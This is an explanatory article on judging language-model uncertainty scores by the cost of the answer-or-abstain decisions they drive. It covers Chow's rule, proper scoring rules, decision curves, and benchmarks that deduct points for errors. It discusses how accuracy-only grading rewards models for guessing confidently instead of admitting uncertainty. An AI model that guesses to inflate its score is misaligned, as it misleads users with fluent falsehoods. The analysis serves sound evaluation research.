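# Judging language model uncertainty scores by the cost of the decisions they drive

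## From a confidence score to a decision

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing which tokens tend to follow which. People use these models to answer questions, but some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones usually read as fluently as the right ones. Uncertainty estimation is research on how to tell them apart. Its methods give each answer a number, called an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

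Researchers mostly compare uncertainty scores by statistical measures, such as how reliably a score ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. But a company that runs its help desk on a language model has to decide what to do with each answer. It can show the answer to the customer, abstain by withholding it and replying "I don't know", or defer by passing the question to a larger model or a member of staff. Deferral follows the same logic as abstention, except that the second opinion has its own price and error rate. Wrong answers and missing answers both cost the company something, so a score is worth having if it lowers the total cost.

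### Where the scores come from

The scores that take the least compute use token probabilities. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and low probabilities along the answer suggest that it may be wrong. A common variant, P(True), has the model assess its own output. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) show the open model Qwen3-14B a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "True" and "False".

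Other methods ask the model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the model's answers are spread across the groups. Errors that the model makes consistently can go undetected, as Terven and colleagues point out. One can also ask the model to write a confidence figure, such as "80%", next to its answer, but these figures are often too high. A trained probe takes more work because someone has to collect answers already marked right or wrong and fit a classifier that predicts the mark from the model's internal activations or from the text of the question and answer.

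The decision rule needs the probability that an answer is correct. A confidence, s, is a number from 0 to 1 offered as that probability. Other scores must be converted first. Entropy, for example, can exceed 1 and can't be read as a percentage. The usual method is to fit a curve from the score to the share of answers that were correct, using a set of labelled answers. Terven and colleagues use 500 labelled answers for this.

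### The threshold that the payoffs imply

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points and an abstention earn 0. L is the error penalty. If the answer is correct with probability p, giving it earns on average

p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is at least as good whenever p − L(1 − p) ≥ 0, or equivalently p ≥ L/(1 + L). The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The penalty rises steeply as t approaches 1, reaching 99 at t = 0.99.

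*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes printing this rule in the instructions of AI tests. (It mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75; its own formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that look up documents before they answer, sets L = 4, so a knowledge-base assistant should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets L = 0, which lowers the threshold to 0, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy scoring therefore rewards unwarranted guessing.

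Some tests give credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Answering earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the same threshold comes out. The totals match too. Write c, w and a for the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered, with c + w + a = 1. The average score under the abstention reward is

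c + ta = c + t(1 − c − w) = t + (1 − t)(c − Lw).

The last bracket is the average score under the penalty. So at any fixed t, the two schemes rank all systems identically and give a rational test-taker the same incentive.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares two ways of making small open models abstain and finds a difference of 0.006 on the reward scale at t = 0.9. The same difference is 0.063 on the penalty scale. A reader who sees only the first number could easily dismiss the difference.

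L has to come from the application, not the derivation, and people often cannot specify it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that an ideal penalty would reflect real harms, which vary with the task and the user, but settles for explicit thresholds, even if they are somewhat arbitrary. The payoffs also treat all errors as equally bad. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, add that errors and abstentions may be measured in different units, which makes it hard to set a single exchange rate between them.

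One can also decide when to answer without stating the cost of an error. One option is to fix a tolerable error rate among the answers given and maximise coverage, the share of questions answered. Another is to fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as the cost-based one, which is to answer when the probability of error is below a threshold, abstain when it is above, and randomise at the threshold where necessary. The threshold implies a cost for errors even if nobody has stated one.

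### Chow's rule

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer weights the consequences of the system's decisions in advance, and the best system minimises the expected loss. Chow also considered an alternative criterion, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Later work on abstention usually cites Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

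Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate the rule in a form that applies directly here. A classifier rejects an observation when the probability of its most likely class is below t, where t depends on the relative losses from an error and a rejection. Under the scoring used above, an abstention loses 1 point compared with a correct answer, and an error loses 1 + L. The ratio of the first loss to the second is 1/(1 + L), or 1 − t. At t = 0.9, one error therefore loses as many points as ten abstentions.

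Under Chow's rule, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold t the score falls. If t is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. A score can therefore be badly off far from t without affecting the decision, but even a small error close to t can change it.

### Utility, and two policies that need no score

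The utility at threshold t, U_t, is the share of questions answered correctly minus L times the share answered wrongly. Two policies that ignore the score serve as baselines. Always abstaining gives U_t = 0 at every threshold. Always answering gives U_t = A − L(1 − A), where A is the model's accuracy over all questions, and this is positive only if A exceeds t. Anyone who knows the model's approximate accuracy can pick the better of the two without a score, so a score is useful only if it yields higher utility than both.

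Results are easier to interpret when the utility is written in a second way. Moon notes that the gain over abstaining on the reward scale, (1 − t)U_t, equals coverage multiplied by the difference between the accuracy of the given answers and t. The sign of U_t therefore depends only on whether that accuracy exceeds t, while coverage scales the size of the gain or loss.

Ten example answers have confidences 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The first, second, third, fifth, sixth and eighth are correct. The policy being tested gives an answer when its confidence is at least t.

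| t | L | Answers given (right / wrong) | U_t with the threshold | U_t always answering | U_t always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 / 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 / 1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 / 1 | −0.6 | −3.0 | 0 |

At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the score does better than both reference policies. At 0.9 it still does far better than answering everything, but worse than always abstaining. Four answers reach this threshold and three of them are right. One error at this penalty cancels nine correct answers, so the accuracy of 0.75 is below the 0.9 needed to match abstaining. Coverage is 0.4, so the gain over abstaining on the reward scale is 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.9) = −0.06, and dividing by 1 − t gives −0.6.

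The rule's arithmetic is sound, and it guarantees a non-negative average payoff when s is the true probability of being correct. If the confidences were accurate, each of the two answers at 0.95 would be worth half a point on average and each of the two at 0.9 would be worth nothing, giving a utility of +0.1. The shortfall comes entirely from the fourth answer, which was wrong despite a confidence of 0.9.

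That could be overconfidence or bad luck. Even if all four confidences were exactly right, the chance of at least one error would be about 27%, and ten answers are too few to tell which it was. The distinction becomes important with a larger sample, because *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In the example, a threshold just above 0.9 would have accepted only the two answers at 0.95, both correct, for a utility of 0.2. Someone with enough labelled answers could find such a correction, but not from the confidences alone.

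### What the usual metrics leave out

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. ECE does not measure whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones, or which side of the decision threshold t the gaps fall on.

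Suppose all ten answers above had a confidence of 0.6. Six of the ten are correct, so the ECE would be 0. But a threshold on a constant score lets through either every answer or none. At t = 0.5 every answer would pass, so the utility would be 0.2, the same as always answering. The original confidences give a utility of 0.4 despite a much worse ECE, which is 0.23 if each distinct confidence forms its own group and 0.11 if the top five answers form one group and the bottom five another.

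AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It ignores the size of the scores and therefore where they lie relative to t. In the example there are 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Halve every confidence and it stays at 0.83, because the order has not changed. Yet no answer now reaches 0.5, and the utility at that threshold falls from 0.4 to 0. (At t = 0.9 the same halving happens to help, since it blocks the expensive error.)

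AURC is the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, as the system moves from giving only its most confident answer to giving all of them. It also depends only on the order of the scores and ignores the threshold in use. Franc and colleagues show that it equals the expected error rate among the answers given when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. A help desk with a fixed penalty operates at one point on the curve rather than at a random coverage, so the rest of the area does not affect its costs.

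The order of the scores still matters. Franc and colleagues show that a score which ranks answers exactly by their probability of error is enough to build the optimal policy, if the cutoff is set correctly. AUROC and AURC indicate what a score could achieve with a well-chosen cutoff. Unlike them, proper scoring rules such as the Brier score take the size of the confidence into account, and they amount to averages of threshold utilities over many values of t.

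### The score, the rule and the model's own choice

A utility figure can measure how much information a score carries, how well a particular threshold on that score works, or how well the model itself chooses between answering and writing "I don't know", with no outside threshold. Terven and colleagues tested all three with one model, on 2,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Their utility is (1 − t)U_t, averaged over the thresholds t = 0.65 and t = 0.85.

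| What decides whether to answer | TriviaQA: utility | TriviaQA: coverage | NQ-Open: utility | NQ-Open: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, with the threshold in its prompt | −0.141 | 79% | −0.279 | 57% |
| Threshold on raw P(True) | −0.075 | 71% | −0.229 | 51% |
| Threshold on calibrated P(True) | +0.024 | 20% | −0.031 | 11% |
| Threshold on a calibrated trained selector | +0.042 | 31% | −0.012 | 10% |
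| Nothing: always abstain | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Raw and calibrated P(True) have the same AUROC on TriviaQA, 0.779, because calibration did not change the order of the answers. Yet raw P(True) does worse than abstaining while calibrated P(True) does better, entirely because calibration changed the values compared with the threshold. The trained selector, a separate score learned from 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, raises the AUROC to 0.852. Its better ranking led to higher utility at both thresholds, with U_t rising from 0.14 to 0.22 at t = 0.65 and from almost zero to 0.05 at t = 0.85.

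On NQ-Open the selector again ranks answers much better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, but a user would still have done better not to use the system. Of the answers it let through, 43% were wrong, while the two thresholds allow at most 35% and 15%. Terven and colleagues had fitted the calibration on TriviaQA and reused it unchanged on NQ-Open. Part of the deficit may be a grading artefact, because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches with a reference answer, and a partial human review found correct answers that it had rejected. With those corrections, the selector's utility is −0.004, with an interval that includes zero.

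Moon's results on twelve versions of small open models support the same conclusion. At t = 0.75, a threshold on raw P(True) gave a U_t of about −0.4. Recalibrating on labelled answers from the same questions raised U_t slightly above zero, but it was below zero again when Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, another set of factual questions. An outside threshold guarantees that the system never answers more questions as t rises, but it does not guarantee a gain.

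A model's choice to answer or abstain needs separate measures, because a model can have a good signal about its errors and fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) counts how often that choice matches the one Chow's rule would give for the model's stated confidence. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* doesn't use confidence scores. Its tests give commercial products only the questions, not the penalty, and apply L = 4 afterwards, so the results reflect how readily each product abstains by default.

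Such a habit amounts to an unwritten threshold, which researchers can estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates it for Google's Gemma 27B. With no threshold in its instructions, the model tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 0.39. If that confidence were accurate, 0.39 would be the right threshold for a user who loses about 0.6 points for a wrong answer.

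## How the Brier score, the log score and decision curves measure decision cost

Computing U_t requires choosing a threshold t. A researcher who publishes an uncertainty score usually can't choose one value for all readers, because one may run a trivia app and another a pharmacy helpline. Proper scoring rules avoid this choice by averaging over all thresholds, and each rule weights them differently. Decision curves, which come from medicine, plot the result at every threshold and leave the choice to the reader.

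### Proper scoring rules

Let y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule S(s, y) assigns a penalty to the confidence s once y is known, and researchers average the penalties over a test set, so lower is better. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected penalty is

p S(s, 1) + (1 − p) S(s, 0).

The rule is proper if no confidence has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, s = p, and strictly proper if every other confidence has a higher expected penalty.

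The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is the squared error (s − y)². Its expected value is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on s, and it is smallest at s = p, so honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty. Overstating or understating the probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to that penalty. The second term remains even for an honest forecaster, because the outcome is uncertain.

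The log score, or log loss, is −ln s for a correct answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. The derivative of its expected value is −p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = p, so this rule is strictly proper too. Some natural-looking rules are not proper, such as the absolute error |s − y|. Its expected value, p + s(1 − 2p), is a straight line in s, so someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right minimizes the expected error by reporting 100%.

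### Proper scores as averages of decision costs

Consider a user with threshold t who gives an answer when s ≥ t. On the scale that rewards an abstention with t points, rejecting a correct answer costs 1 − t, accepting a wrong one costs t, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. Let C_t, the decision cost, be the average over all questions. With A again standing for the model's accuracy over all questions,

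C_t = (1 − t)(A − U_t),

so at a fixed t the score with the lower decision cost has the higher utility.

Now take one answer and let t vary. If the answer is correct, every user whose threshold is above s rejects it. With a constant weight of 2 on all thresholds, their costs add up to

∫ₛ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − s)².

If the answer is wrong, every user whose threshold is at or below s accepts it, and the costs add up to

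∫₀ˢ 2t dt = s².

These are the two values of the Brier score. With the weight 1/(t(1 − t)) instead, the factors cancel and the same two integrals become

∫ₛ¹ dt/t = −ln s and ∫₀ˢ dt/(1 − t) = −ln(1 − s),

which is log loss.

Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, showed that this holds in general. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes/no outcome is an average of this kind, with some non-negative weight w(t). The reason is easiest to see for a score with a derivative. Honest reporting has to be optimal whatever p is, so

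p S′(p, 1) + (1 − p) S′(p, 0) = 0 for every p,

where the prime marks the derivative with respect to the confidence. It follows that S′(p, 0)/p equals −S′(p, 1)/(1 − p), and this common value is the weight w(p). As the confidence rises past t, the penalty for a wrong answer grows at the rate t w(t), while the penalty for a correct one falls at the rate (1 − t) w(t). Integrating these rates gives the averages above. The converse is simpler: each user's expected cost is lowest when s = p, so any non-negative weighting of users gives a proper score.

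Shuford, Albert and Massengill had published an integral of this type in 1966. Savage found an equivalent form in 1971, which Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, write as

S(s, y) = φ(y) − φ(s) − φ′(s)(y − s),

where φ is a convex function and its second derivative is the weight. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives the constant weight of 2, and hence the Brier score. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extended the result to forecasts of averages and quantiles. They also recommend plotting the cost against the threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one score's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, it is better under every proper scoring rule and for every user. If the curves cross, two proper rules can disagree about which score is better, and the weights settle it.

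### What the weights assume about users

A constant weight describes users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because the error penalty is L = t/(1 − t), it is below 1 for half of these users, above 9 for 10% and above 99 for 1%. That may suit a trivia app, but it puts nearly all the weight on users unlike those of a pharmacy helpline.

What counts as an even spread depends on how the costs are scaled, so choosing one is not neutral either. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) uses a different scale, on which a uniform weight gives log loss and the weight t(1 − t) gives the Brier score.

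For log loss, substituting the penalty L = t/(1 − t) turns dt/(t(1 − t)) into dL/L. Every tenfold range of penalties, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, therefore gets the same total weight. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the total weight is infinite and no actual population of users could match this weighting.

This is why extreme thresholds account for most of the log loss when a model is confidently wrong. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.999 has a log loss of 6.9, and two thirds of that comes from thresholds above 0.9. Those thresholds contribute about 19% of the Brier penalty for the same answer. A single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the average log loss infinite, however good the other confidences are.

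In an example from solar flare forecasting by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts have a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean forecasts have an infinite log loss, because they gave zero probability to an outcome that occurred, while Dublin's log loss is 0.587. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score makes giving zero probability to something extremely improbable "an unforgivable sin". He found this value judgement unacceptable, though someone who faces rare but ruinous errors might accept it.

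The difference also affects training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers rewarding a language model with 1 point for a correct answer, minus a scoring-rule penalty on its stated confidence. If the model reports p honestly, its expected reward with the Brier score simplifies to p², so a more accurate answer always earns more. With log loss it is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which falls until p is about 0.27. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right earns −0.19 on average. An answer has to be about 65% likely to be right before it pays better than the deliberate error.

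One can also design a weight for a particular purpose. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does so for AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps and forecast whether they will succeed. One of its weights follows a Beta(2, 4) distribution, which puts about 80% of its mass on thresholds below 0.5. The paper associates low thresholds with overconfident forecasts of success. With costs of t and 1 − t, however, this weight makes a failure forecast as a certain success cost half as much as a success forecast as a certain failure. To make the first mistake cost more than the second, the weight has to be on high thresholds.

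Even AUROC is an average of decision costs if the confidences are calibrated. Hand showed this in 2009, and Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, restate it. In the notation used here,

AUROC = 1 − C̄/(2A(1 − A)),

where C̄ is the average decision cost when the thresholds have the same distribution as the model's own confidences. Comparing two models by AUROC therefore means judging each by a different set of users. Hand's objection was that a model's confidences estimate outcomes and carry no information about how much an error costs.

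### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted a way to judge medical prediction models by their consequences without a full study of costs and preferences. Their starting point is the risk of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t, the net benefit is

(share of patients treated who have the disease) − t/(1 − t) × (share treated who do not).

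Net benefit becomes U_t when "treated" is replaced with "answered" and "have the disease" with "are correct". A decision curve plots net benefit against t, along with the curves for treating everyone and treating no one, which correspond to always answering and always abstaining.

Thresholds in medicine are usually low, because missing a disease tends to be worse than treating someone needlessly. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) use prostate biopsies as an example in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. In their hypothetical study, the prediction model has the highest net benefit at every plotted threshold above 2 or 3%. Below that, biopsying everyone is slightly better. The plot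 ends at 20% because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

A net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. Likewise, a U_t of 0.07 for a language model is worth as much as 7 correct answers per 100 questions with no wrong answers.

Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose the threshold. The harms should determine the range of sensible thresholds, and only then does one look for the highest curve within that range. They also recommend accounting for what it takes to obtain the prediction. For language models, that would include the compute for asking the same question ten times to measure semantic entropy, which U_t leaves out.

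### Two scores whose curves cross

The ten example answers, six of them correct, can show what happens when curves cross. We call the original confidences, which ran from 0.3 to 0.95, the graded score. A cruder, two-level score gives 0.95 to three of the correct answers and 0.4 to the other seven.

| t | L | U_t, graded | U_t, two-level | C_t, graded | C_t, two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
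| 0.75 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.030 |

The two-level score lets through the same three correct answers and no wrong ones at all three thresholds. At t = 0.5, the graded score lets through enough additional correct answers to offset two errors at that penalty. The curves cross at t = 2/3, where L = 2. The graded score is at least as good as the two-level score below that threshold and no better above it.

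The Brier scores are almost identical, 0.1725 for the graded score and 0.1728 for the two-level one. The two-level score has the better log loss, 0.495 against 0.538, because log loss puts more weight on thresholds near 0.9. The graded score has the better AUROC, 0.83 against 0.75. A help desk with a penalty of 9 could not learn from any of these figures that one score gives it a utility of 0.3 and the other −0.6.

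Splitting the Brier score into parts explains the near-tie. Dimitriadis and colleagues recalibrate the confidences by fitting the best non-decreasing curve from confidence to the share correct. Miscalibration is how much this improves the score. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated confidences beat a constant forecast of the overall accuracy. The graded score has better discrimination (0.115 against 0.069) but higher miscalibration (0.048 against 0.001), and the two differences nearly cancel.

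Recalibration could therefore make the graded score better overall, though not at every threshold. At t = 0.9, the recalibrated score's utility is below the two-level score's 0.3, even when the recalibration is fitted to these same ten answers, which biases the result in its favor.

### Which thresholds to average over

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that an average over all thresholds can rank the wrong test higher. They suppose that 20% of patients have a disease that is fatal if missed and easy to cure if found. One test detects 95% of cases but wrongly flags half of the healthy patients. The other detects half of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients. Doctors would want the first test, and at a threshold of 5% its net benefit is higher, 0.169 against 0.098. Yet its Brier score is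 much worse, 0.41 against 0.14, if a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0. Replacing these probabilities with the actual disease rates among patients with each result narrows the gap but does not reverse the ranking.

The tests have equal net benefit at a threshold of 20%, and the specific test is better above it. The Brier score gives four fifths of its weight to thresholds above 20%, which no doctor treating this disease would use. Assel and colleagues have used the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building models, but they object to using it to decide which test to use in the clinic.

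Flores and colleagues accept the criticism of the full range but want to keep the average. They propose averaging the decision cost over an interval from a to b that contains the plausible thresholds. This takes no numerical integration. Let clip(x) be x moved to the nearest point of the interval if it falls outside. The average cost is then

[mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a)).

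The printed theorem omits the 2 that appears in their derivation, but this does not change the rankings. When they repeat the comparison of the two tests over thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test does better, scoring 0.12 against 0.18 (lower is better). Another part of their simulation looks wrong, because a model labelled as well calibrated has a worse Brier score than the same model with its risks shifted downwards. A proper score should not produce that result with a million simulated cases. The figures for the two tests do not depend on this part of the simulation.

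Their main example is tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Published standards recommend it at a minimum risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, so the threshold is uncertain only within a narrow range. Flores and colleagues compared four prediction models, one of which they had tuned to a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, the tuned model is the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, its average cost is about 18% lower than theirs, and the ranking stays the same when the bounds change moderately.

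The case for a range is strong when the plausible thresholds are this close together, but weaker when the range is wide enough for the best choice to change within it. In the ten-answer example, the average cost over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 is 0.090 for the two-level score and 0.116 for the graded one. A help desk with a threshold of 0.5 that followed this average would choose the two-level score, even though the graded score is better at that threshold. A decision curve shows that the best option depends on the threshold, which the average hides. In such cases, Vickers and colleagues would conclude that the benefit is unproven, or that it exists only for people with certain preferences.

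One option is to weight the thresholds by how common they are among users. Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, estimate the distribution of thresholds from past decisions. If doctors treated some patients at a predicted risk of 15% and left others untreated at 30%, those choices are evidence of their thresholds. In simulations, the method recovered the true distribution and detected the better of two models in 53% of trials, against 31% for comparing the curves threshold by threshold. It assumes that the doctors acted on the predicted risks. An operator could try to estimate users' thresholds from a record of which answers they accepted at each displayed confidence, provided that they relied on that figure.

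Without such data, choosing the weights is a matter of judgement. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) acknowledges an "intrinsic and fundamental arbitrariness" in the choice. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) uses beta distributions to describe how patients' thresholds vary. Flores and colleagues object that experts would struggle to specify the spread of such a distribution and could more easily name the lowest and highest plausible thresholds.

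Some users may be unable to name even those. Vickers and colleagues answer that such users cannot act on the prediction anyway. They say that someone who doesn't know whether a 40% risk is high or low cannot use it to decide whether to do a biopsy. The same is true of a confidence of 0.8 in a language model's answer.

An organisation may also know its costs well but be unsure how often the model will be right. At a help desk, for example, the share of questions the model gets right can change as customers start asking about a new product. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) addresses the equivalent problem in medicine by fixing the cost ratio and averaging over how common the condition is.

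Averaging U_t instead of the decision cost gives high thresholds disproportionate weight because of the units U_t uses. It assigns a correct answer the same value for every user, while the error penalty has no upper limit. Thresholds above 0.9 make up 18% of the range from 0.5 to 0.99. In a uniform average of U_t over that range, they account for 65% of the total penalty on an error that every user accepts, compared with 23% when averaging the decision cost. Flores and colleagues prefer the decision cost for this reason among others. The distortion is smaller at the low thresholds common in medicine, where L stays below 1, than at the high thresholds a cautious help desk would use.

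*U-Calibration* (2023) takes a more cautious approach than averaging. It measures a set of forecasts by the largest regret that any user with bounded payoffs could have from relying on them. The paper shows that checking scoring rules with a single threshold each is enough to estimate this worst case up to a constant factor, so there is no need to check every possible user. This protects users whom an average would overlook, but it also lets one unlikely threshold determine the result.

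## Benchmarks that deduct points for wrong answers

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Most report accuracy, which sets the error penalty L to 0. Some newer benchmarks deduct points for errors, and a group of mostly OpenAI researchers wants the established benchmarks to do the same.

### Why guessing wins under accuracy grading

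If a benchmark doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, a model trying to maximize its score should never abstain, however little it knows. OpenAI's web page for *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. Guessing a random date gives it a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing.

The same page compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for language models. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but at L = 1 GPT-5-thinking-mini has the higher utility, −0.04 compared with −0.51. A user with that penalty would be better off using neither model, which gives a utility of 0.

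Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks responses out of 10. Its guidelines suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so an abstention may score lower than a partly invented answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0 would have a calibration error of 0.

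Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks that reward guessing therefore lead to models that guess.

Guessing would matter less if models could learn every fact, and the theoretical half of their work explains why they can't. It compares writing valid text with the easier task of recognising it. Any language model can act as a classifier that accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff, namely 1 divided by the number of possible errors. On a test made up half of valid texts and half of random errors, the theorem is

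(share of errors in what the model writes) ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong texts, and δ measures miscalibration at the cutoff. Both corrections are small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right and the model has learned its training text well. No classifier can recognise a birthday that never appeared in the training data, so a model trained only to imitate text will invent birthdays. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

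The theorem covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages can teach the model to abstain, but accuracy grading discourages abstaining.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Human exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, a practice called negative marking. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics competitions in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. Deducting a quarter of a point on a question with five options sets t at 0.2, the chance that a blind guess is right. On average, a candidate then gains nothing by guessing blindly, but one who can rule out an option still gains by guessing.

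Exam candidates know the marking rule in advance, but most earlier research on hallucination (the invention of plausible falsehoods) deducted points without telling the model. The September 2025 preprint proposed stating the threshold and penalty in every question. When the penalty L is hidden, a model that answers readily does best if L is low, and one that often abstains does best if L is high, so only a model that is always right can be best at every L. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust how often it abstains and score best at every L.

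The preprint also proposed doing this in established benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Separate hallucination tests already existed, but developers focused more on the many tests that reward guessing.

In the April 2026 version in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues call a question with a stated scoring rule "open rubric" and one without it "closed rubric". They also replace the deduction in the prompt with an equivalent credit of t for abstaining, which makes the incentive easier to see. In a small check, they found that stating deductions instead gave similar results. Moon reused the prompts and gives their wording. For t above 0, the prompt includes an instruction to abstain below the threshold and the credit for doing so. For t = 0, the instruction is to never abstain and to make a best guess.

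### The *Nature* experiment

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. The method has the model answer each question twice and judge whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The test used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The instructions for rerunning it, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy…"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) Each model answered the plain questions and then open-rubric versions at t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9). Each table cell gives the score without the consistency check, then with it.

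| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

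The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, by 3 to 13 points. But it also reduces the share of wrong answers (the first column minus the second) from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. With an open rubric, the check raises every model's score at all four penalties.

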